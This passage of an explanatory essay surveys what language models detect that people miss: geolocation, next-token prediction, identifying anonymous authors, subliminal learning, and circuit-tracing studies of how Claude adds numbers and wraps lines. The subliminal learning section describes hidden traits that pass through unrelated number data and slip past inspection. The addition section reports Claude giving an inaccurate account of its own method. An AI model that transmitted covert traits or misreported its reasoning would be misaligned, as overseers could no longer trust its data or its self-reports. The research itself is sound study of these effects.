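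Alexander had wondered whether he was like a chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree because it cannot imagine a helicopter. He came away somewhat reassured, because the model seemed to use cues people can understand (vegetation, sky, the colour of water and types of rock) and failed when the picture contained too little information.

An expert player came close to matching o3, which makes the ability look even less alien. Sam Patterson, whose rating put him just short of GeoGuessr's top division, played five rounds against the model. Willison (2025) reports that Patterson's guesses were closer in three rounds, but o3 narrowly won on points because its guesses were so close in the other two. Patterson also planted false location data in some images, and o3 detected that the coordinates did not fit the scene. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that after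 about 20 rounds he judged o3 comparable to a player at the game's Master I level or better. A web search probably helped o3 in one round, set in Austria.

Alexander doubts that this match shows the model's limits. Patterson did not use Piper's prompt, and about half the examples showed place names. When a test is that easy, good players all get similarly high scores, and small differences decide who wins. Alexander also questions whether any person could have identified the beach or the rocks.

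The model's written reasons are only partial evidence of how it reached its answers. Alexander thought it settled on the right plain more quickly than its reasons justified. The river picture provides a better check because he changed the information the model had. The model had ranked the Mekong low on the grounds that dams had recently turned its water from brown to blue-green. When he added in a new session that the photograph dated from 2008, the Mekong moved up to first place, as expected if that reason had affected the ranking. The model then chose a stretch of the river more than a thousand miles from the right one.

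## Language models that detect patterns in text people miss

Text can contain cues that readers overlook, and training pushes a language model to use any that help it predict the next word. The simplest way to find out how much people miss is to have them try the same task.

### Competing with a model at prediction

Models divide text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. The usual score for a predictor is its perplexity:

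perplexity = 2^*L*, where *L* = average of −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to the token that came next, so *L* is the training error defined earlier, averaged over many tokens and using base-2 logarithms. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Suppose a model gives four true tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. The values of −log₂ *p* are 1, 3, 1 and 3. Their average is 2, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

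A cruder score, top-1 accuracy, is the share of tokens for which the predictor's top guess is right. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured it in people with an online game. Players guessed each token of a random passage from a collection of web pages, seeing the right token after each guess. Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same collection. GPT-Neo-125M, about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, scored higher than every player.

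Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. People may have been at a disadvantage because models split words in odd ways, since the gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. But another group had found a similar gap using a podcast transcript, where 50 people's combined guesses were right 28% of the time and GPT-2's 36%.

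Perplexity is harder to measure in people, because nobody can state 50,000 probabilities for every token. The experimenters got round this by asking for ratios. A person's probabilities *h* for all possible tokens *x* must add up to 1, so the probability of the true token *y* is

*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ [*h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)]

If the true token is "cat", and someone thinks "dog" and "fish" are each half as likely as "cat" and nothing else is possible, the relative likelihoods sum to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the person's probability for "cat" is 1/2, or 50%.

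In a second game, 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the true one and one proposed by the smallest version of GPT-2. They rated how likely a given candidate was to be the true one, choosing from 11 levels between 1% and 99%. Because GPT-2 mostly proposes likely tokens, a few proposals per passage cover most of the sum over possible tokens, and a correction accounts for how often GPT-2 proposes each one. The scoring rule was designed so that players would gain nothing by spotting which candidate came from GPT-2.

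People's estimated perplexity was worse than that of the small GPT-2 models, but this result is less certain than the one for top-1 accuracy. Some players found the scoring confusing, and most people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. Some of their high perplexity probably comes from these problems rather than from misjudging the text. The method also tends to make every predictor look better than it is. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore claim only that human perplexity is high, not that their estimate is precise.

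### A task nobody performs for its own sake

GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote it much worse. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, including dull ones. One passage on the game's website was a newspaper caption that ended with "Buy Photo". Readers learn to ignore such words, but a model can learn from thousands of web pages that they follow a caption.

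Being superhuman at prediction does not make a model superhuman at reading or writing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good predictor may still be poor at planning, and that models may have outperformed people at prediction partly because they store more general knowledge. Knowing thousands of surnames, for example, helps a model predict text, but it is a familiar kind of knowledge.

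Shlegeris and colleagues draw a more modest lesson: researchers who study the insides of models should expect a model to detect more in a text than they do, and so to have features for things they haven't noticed. Researchers can't tell from a total score what those things are, so they need to ask a more specific question. Who wrote the text is a good question, because knowing something about the writer helps to predict the next word.

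### Inferring facts about the writer

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested nine language models on 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The models had to infer up to eight facts about each user, such as age, income, place of birth and relationship status. Accuracy reached 85% on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. In one example, a user complained of having to wait for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 recognised the term as a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

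The experimenters checked whether the models had memorised the comments, and found nothing beyond a few common links and quotations. But they had no independent record of who the users were, so they worked out the answers themselves by reading the profiles, which took about 112 hours. They could see the names of the forums, which the models could not, and used a search engine for the hardest cases. A score of 85% therefore means that a model agreed with a careful, better-informed person 85% of the time.

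This design could not have revealed a cue that people cannot detect, because every question was about a fact that some labeller could infer. It did show that the models could do the work for about a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time. In several cases, a labeller had to look something up but a model needed only the text.

### Naming the writer

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 some of her unpublished writing and asked who wrote it. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), it named her from a short extract of a political column. A friend got the same answer on another computer, so the model had not simply read her name from her account. Piper writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model also recognised work from her schooldays and from genres she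 had never published in.

Piper had been giving this test to new models privately, and earlier ones had generally made flattering wrong guesses, naming other writers. That suggests the ability was fairly new rather than something people had missed for years. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that one of its writers, Tom Chivers, got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. His test is weaker because the model might have seen the book in training. Claude failed with people who had published nothing under their own names.

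*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. The team gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidate authors. The largest collection was 15,136 anonymous reviews, by 3,342 people, of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. One member of the team had helped to run the conference, and only he handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

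How much a person had written, or how well known they were, made an enormous difference:

| Writer | Texts for which Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no posts in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction author with no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Fiction author with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there | 50% |
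| Fiction author with more than 10,000 ratings there | 100% |

Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results, because the conference reviews were private and the public texts appeared after Claude Opus 5.5 was released. The model still named the user behind 17% of the Reddit comments, and an author for 43% of the new research papers that a detector had not labelled as AI-written.

Ruling out topic clues is more difficult. Reviewers who cite their own work give a strong clue to their identity, and Fable 5.2 named 80% of such reviewers in a set of published reviews, against 17% of the others. For 34 new papers, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 either a few keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named at least one author for 12% of the papers from the keywords and 53% from the title and abstract. Given the full text and asked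 who wrote it, it was right for 76%. The full text helped, but it contains more about a paper's subject as well as more of its authors' style.

In a further experiment, another model reworded the texts to disguise their style while keeping the content. Accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private reviews, but Opus 5.5's accuracy on papers fell only from 35% to 31%. Identification seems to depend heavily on wording for reviews but very little for papers.

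To set a human baseline, Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, asked 20 graduate researchers to pick the author of a paper from its title and abstract. Each researcher judged five papers, and each paper had five candidate authors, all experts in the same area. The researchers put the right person first 11% of the time. The model Qwen2.5-72B did so 42% of the time on the same kind of task.

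The model was right 42% of the time, nearly four times as often as people but only about twice as often as random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Chance is the better baseline because people did worse than chance, perhaps because they leaned towards famous names. The model's advantage also depended on how closely the other candidates matched the author's subject. With the closest matches, its shortlists averaged 2.78 names and included the true author about 51% of the time, while random shortlists of that length would include him about 56% of the time. In this test, at least, the model seems to have relied on topic to identify the author.

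A person could follow most of the reasons that models give. In one case, Fable 5.2 cited a reviewer's description of his own field, his view of a specialist dispute, and his combination of British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. A close colleague might have recognised him from the same clues, but no colleague is that familiar with the writing of thousands of other people.

Such reasons do not always determine a model's answer, though. Desai and colleagues also had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. When the researchers changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, its verdicts changed no more than they did between repeated runs of the same prompt, so the dates had apparently not determined them.

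### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The patterns in authorship can at least be put into words. Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper the following year. The procedure, in its best-known form, is:

1. Give a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of short sequences of numbers.
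3. Throw away every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the sequences that remain. The student never sees the instruction.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student now answers "owl" much more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per student and added politicians to the list of preferences. In their most extreme result, a control version of the model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%.

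They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, but its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes the patterns as invisible to human inspection and notes that Cloud and colleagues' searches failed too. Those searches included asking language models to judge the data and putting the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them.

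The effect varies erratically between models, animals and training tasks. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, Ministral 8B showed almost none of it, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Many of Qwen's answers about animals also no longer answered the question cleanly, so the training had disturbed more than the preference. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through eight further kinds of training task, though one of them, summarising, transmitted a love of whales almost perfectly and a love of giraffes not at all.

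Skills can also pass from a teacher model to a student model, at least in part. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers counted letters more accurately than the control student, which scored 26.6%, but far less accurately than the teacher. A student built on a different model gained almost nothing.

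### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues had likewise found that the transfer failed when teacher and student came from different starting models. They also gave a theoretical result that helps to explain why. In a simple form, it goes like this. Let both networks start with the same weights, and let a small training step change the teacher's by Δ_T. On some input *x*, the teacher's outputs change by about *J*Δ_T, where the table of numbers *J* records how much each output moves when each weight moves. Now train the student for one small step to match the teacher's outputs on *x*, using squared error. The student's weights change by

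Δ_S = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T

where η is the step size, as before. Multiplying the two changes together, weight by weight, and adding up gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher, and it usually moves at least slightly the same way. This holds for any *x*, including one that has nothing to do with owls. The argument requires the same *J* for both networks, which is why they need the same starting weights. If they start differently, weight number 5,000 in one network has no particular connection with weight number 5,000 in the other.

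*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a toy experiment that shows the same thing without any language. The teacher model learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has some extra outputs that play no part in the task. The student model learns only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise, which have no hidden meaning for people to miss. Its training includes no digits or labels, yet it still picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

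The theorem covers a teacher whose weights have changed, but in the owl procedure the teacher differs from the student only in having been given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in one direction. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and adding it without any instruction reproduced the effect. This account may be incomplete, because Hadley and Gultepe found a matching direction in the student only when they had shifted the teacher's activations directly, not when they had used an instruction.

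Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the numbers have any meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Adding random noise to the weights should obscure the signal if it consists of such associations. If the signal instead comes from accidental connections inside the network, the noise should create more of them and strengthen the transfer, provided that teacher and student get the same noise. With noise added, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that accidental connections are the whole explanation.

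The numbers are therefore more like a message in a book code, where each number refers to a place in a particular edition. Somebody without that edition cannot read the message, but is not missing a concept. The prompt test fits this comparison, because even a language model could not find the trait by reading the numbers. The trait appeared only after training, which changes the weights directly.

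### How far the explanation goes

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) think the effect is even more fragile than this. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small number of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when they were blank.

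Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the transfer when they trained the whole of a very small network. They also found it between models that started with different weights. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
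|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, trained on data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is then usually rare and weak. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that made the student models worse at language in general.

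These weaker cases need another explanation, and part of it may be how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only those frequencies. In Pythia models, this kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer within a single model, but in OLMo models only 5% to 36%. A person could count those frequencies in a spreadsheet without realising that they favoured owls. Models that learn from similar text may also come to share a few faint associations between numbers and animals, in which case the data would contain a pattern after all.

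*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training a student on one teacher's numbers often strengthens related traits as well. A student pushed towards tigers may also move towards lions because of how it represents animals, whatever the numbers contain, so this transfer does not show that the numbers have a meaning.

People can identify the hidden trait with the right tools. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies it by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that represent words in the original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a piece of text that describes what the training did. Both methods require access to a model, just as Pierce and Griffin needed a detector to hear the bats.

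## How Claude adds numbers and tracks line length

Anyone can check whether a language model has added 36 and 59 correctly, or whether it has correctly judged that a word fits at the end of a line, but how models do these things was unexplained until recently. Researchers at Anthropic have partly explained both for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024.

### A copy that people can read

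Claude's two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token with large sets of neurons. Because of superposition, most of these neurons have no clear meaning on their own. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers. The substitute resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP layers' output instead of reconstructing its own input. It has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. Claude with this substitute in place of its MLP layers is called the replacement model.

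The copy reproduced the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers with an average error of 21.7%. The best copy of a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The test excluded the easiest predictions.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct for these errors. They measure the gap between the substitute and the original at each point and add it back as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

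With attention fixed, features influence one another by simple arithmetic. If feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ and its connection to feature *t* has weight *w*ₛₜ, then

input to *t* = Σ *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where the sum covers everything that feeds into *t*, including error nodes. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, with features as points and contributions as arrows running from the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program discards the less important parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the points and costs about 20% of the explanation. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

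The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervene on Claude itself. They might set a group of features to the negative of their normal values and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Adding 36 and 59

To find out what each addition feature responds to, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that Claude splits the problem between paths that run in parallel:

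| Stage | Approximate path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combining them | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Together, the two results pick out 95. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the approximate path narrows the sum to, say, 88 to 97, only 95 fits. (A further path of medium precision helps with the narrowing.)

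The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such a step. A feature becomes active when its input is positive, and that input is a part that depends on the first number plus a part that depends on the second. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the input for the sum *a* + *b*, it follows that

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

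A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then have to be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore can't detect a sum in one step. It has to detect particular pairings first, and later features can combine the pairings that give the same sum.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path collapsed but the approximate path stayed mostly intact. Claude then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, but Claude answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The evidence that the paths are separate is stronger, because reversing the approximate features did not affect the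 last-digit path.

Claude also uses these features where there is no plus sign. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the 6-plus-9 feature active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the article's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6. This is good evidence that Claude reuses the same arithmetic in different contexts rather than memorising particular sums. How it recognises that a reference or a table calls for addition is still unexplained.

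### The method Claude described

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the attribution graph for its answer to the sum contained the same features as before and did not show the procedure Claude had described.

Claude learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, whereas its method of adding developed because it produced right answers, so the two did not have to match. Its account was partly right, since the method it described and the one it used both involve looking up 6 plus 9. This was a single exchange, so it is weak evidence about how reliable models' descriptions of themselves are in general.

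### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the addition prompts. They write that even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered three years, of which the second, labelled B, was 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how Claude had worked out which option was correct, because that depended on attention. Error nodes can also hide how Claude reached its output. When the researchers gave Claude a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost every node in the part of the graph for that request was an error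 node. The graphs also omit features that are inactive because other features have suppressed them, even though that suppression is sometimes what matters.

The interventions are a fairly coarse test. The researchers usually changed several features at once, at whichever layer gave the largest effect, and kept attention fixed. In a broader check, the copy and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew quickly in later layers.

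People outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's internals to repeat the work, but they can apply the method to models with public weights, using code announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

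### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, took a different approach. They began with how models represent numbers, and studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the same 10,000 sums right. In each model, the activations for a number *a* lie close to a shape that the researchers call a generalised helix. Nine quantities describe a point on it: *a* itself, and

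cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives the position of a hand on a dial with *T* marks. On the ten-mark dial, 6, 36, 46 and 56 share the same position, so the hand's position gives the last digit. The two-mark dial separates odd numbers from even ones.

To add on a dial, one turns the hand. For 36 + 59, the hand of the ten-mark dial starts at 6 and moves forward 9 marks, past the top and round to 5. On the hundred-mark dial, it moves from 36 to 95. A network can find the new position by combining the old ones, because

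cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and there is a similar rule for the sine. The hundred-mark dial could give the last two digits by itself if the network could read it exactly. But its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the ten-mark dial, so it helps to combine a rough reading of one with a sharp reading of the other. That is much like Claude's division of labour, and Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts broadly compatible. But they also found important features in Claude for numbers that begin with particular digits, and no dial describes those.

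Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's activations with the helix for the right number, which raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the right number's complete activations raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

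The idea of adding with dials came from much smaller networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how one-layer networks trained on modular addition combine angles in this way. In modular addition, totals wrap round like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Another group soon found that some networks solve the same problem by a different method, which they named "Pizza". An explanation of one network therefore may not apply to another, even one trained on the same task. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that another small network matches the original periodic mechanism almost perfectly.

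*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary base-ten addition when it reasons about things that repeat, such as months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts the result to month 2. It does not use the small networks' shortcut, which would be to add directly on a twelve-mark dial. The study traced part of the addition to 28 neurons that the model reuses for cycles of 7, 12 and 24, but the study covers only this one model.

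### Where is the carry?

Neither account of two-digit addition includes carrying. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt both accounts. If carrying is essential to addition, the mechanisms researchers have found may be only an incidental part of how models add. Another group has shown that probes can detect information about carries in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it.

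The objection is weaker for 36 + 59. The approximate path uses both numbers in full, so its estimate of about 92 already includes the carried ten. This helps less with long numbers, where the estimate would have to be extremely precise to determine the middle digits.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity, which they then round with some noise. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account of this kind that predicts a typical mistake. When a model adds ten-digit numbers, noise may push the carry across a rounding boundary, making a digit off by one.

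Other researchers have concluded that large language models rely on collections of rules of thumb and have no systematic procedure for carrying. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small network trained on multiplication with suitably formatted digits developed an explicit representation of the carry. This suggests that large models may lack such a representation because their training on general text never required one.

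### Counting characters without seeing them

Many emails, computer programs and court rulings break their lines at a fixed width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths in characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku still predicts the breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that by the third line Claude usually predicted the breaks correctly.

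In one example, the lines could hold 50 characters and the current one had reached 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. That would bring the line to 52, so Claude should start a new one. To do so, Claude needs the current character count, the line width and the length of a word it has not yet written.

Claude estimates the number of characters in a line so far with attention heads, which are units within an attention layer that each draw on earlier tokens in their own way. In effect, the heads multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, roughly the average number of characters in a token, so ten tokens would suggest about 40 characters. They then correct for unusually long or short tokens. The five most important heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the true count,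 and eleven heads across two layers account for 97%.

A set of activations can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the points formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. Mice have somewhat similar brain cells that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

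The coiled curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts apart in a small space. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need very large activations, and giving each count its own dimension would take up 150 dimensions.

### Comparing the count with the width

Claude represents the width of the lines on a second curve. An attention head compares the two by turning one of them so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The idea is easier to see if each curve is a circle. Let ω be the angle for one character, so that count *i* is at (cos ω*i*, sin ω*i*) and width *k* is at (cos ω*k*, sin ω*k*). The head turns the count forward by *d* characters, multiplies the two points coordinate by coordinate and adds the results:

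cos(ω(*i* + *d*)) × cos(ω*k*) + sin(ω(*i* + *d*)) × sin(ω*k*) = cos(ω(*k* − *i* − *d*))

The result is highest when *k* − *i* = *d*, meaning *d* characters remain. A head with *d* = 5 can signal that five characters are left whether the line is 40 or 100 characters wide. If Claude stored the count and the width as single numbers on a straight line, multiplying them would give a score that grew as the text line filled up, with no peak near the end.

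Claude's actual curves are more complicated, and a single head's response can fit more than one distance. One head responds almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Claude combines several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish all the distances that matter.

Near the end of the network, Claude represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that do not, and such a boundary predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

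By changing the count, Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that Claude uses it. They could change whether Claude predicted a line break in the "aluminum" passage by replacing the count in only the six dimensions of the curve. Removing those dimensions made Claude's predictions of line breaks much worse but had little effect on its other predictions.

The researchers also used the mechanism to find something like an optical illusion. The characters "@@" are common in git diffs, which list changes to computer code, and it may make sense there to start counting a line's length after them. The heads that normally look back to the last line break also attend to "@@". Inserting these characters into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line disrupted Claude's prediction of a break. Somebody who knew only that Claude was good at breaking lines would have had little reason to try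 this. Most of the 180 pairs of characters the researchers tried disrupted the prediction much less, and those that disrupted it most were mainly symbols used in code.

### How much the researchers knew beforehand

A mechanism can be quite unlike anything people do and still be understandable. Nobody learns at school to fit words on a line by rotating curves or to add with dials, but a reader who remembers some trigonometry can follow both methods.

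But the researchers knew what Claude was computing before they started. They could test a feature on every two-digit sum, and they could make text of any width and label every token with the correct count. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues' first attempt to find the mechanism failed. They used only probes, looked for the wrong quantities, and had not realised that Claude stores line width only at the line breaks. One probe, which modelled the count as a straight line, accounted for 98.5% of its variation but did not reveal the curve.

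Features from a dictionary gave the researchers a better starting point, but they could not tell what many of the features did until they tested them on specially constructed text. Ameisen and colleagues, judging only from ordinary text, similarly mistook the 6-plus-9 addition feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as subtly different kinds of refusal. Automated labelling has not solved the problem. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break experiment on publicly available models and found that the automatic descriptions often missed what a feature did in counting.

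It is also unclear how widely the line-break mechanism applies. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in Gemma and Qwen models on four other tasks, including tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found such curves when a model could work out the quantity locally from the tokens. The representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape when the model had to combine information from several positions or extract the quantity from the meaning of the text.

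## Searching models for concepts that have no name

In the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues looked for some kind of character count because they knew Claude had to be keeping one. Nobody can search that way for a concept they have never thought of. Researchers can instead split a model's activations into parts by some general rule, without deciding beforehand what the parts should mean, and then work out what each part responds to. The simplest parts to use are the model's own neurons, but for several years most of the field thought superposition ruled them out.

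### Five concepts in two neurons

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains superposition with an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. One way to do this is to treat the two activations as a point on a sheet of paper and give each concept its own direction from the centre, 72 degrees from the next. Three neighbouring directions might represent "dog", "apple" and "heart". A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's direction and adding the results. If only one concept is active, at strength 1, the result for any concept is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active concept's direction.

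| What is present | Reading for "dog" | Reading for "apple" | Reading for "heart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| A dog and a heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The highest reading is correct when only a dog is present, but when a dog and a heart are both present, the network wrongly reads an apple. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. Confusion is less likely in a large network. Two directions chosen at random among 10,000 neurons typically overlap by about 0.01, so such a network could represent far more than 10,000 concepts as long as few of them are active at once.

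If networks do this, researchers can't identify the concepts by looking at one neuron at a time. The first neuron in the example is active for three of the five concepts, so a researcher who saw only that neuron couldn't tell which of the three was present.

### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to recover the hidden directions from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder with a large dictionary of features, each of which has a direction *d*ᵢ of length 1. For a set of activations *x*, the autoencoder chooses a strength *a*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every feature, and its reconstruction is

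*x̂* = Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

(leaving out a constant that it adds every time). Training adjusts the directions and the rule for choosing strengths so as to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, some of the possible descriptions score as follows:

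| Description | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × A + 4 × B | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
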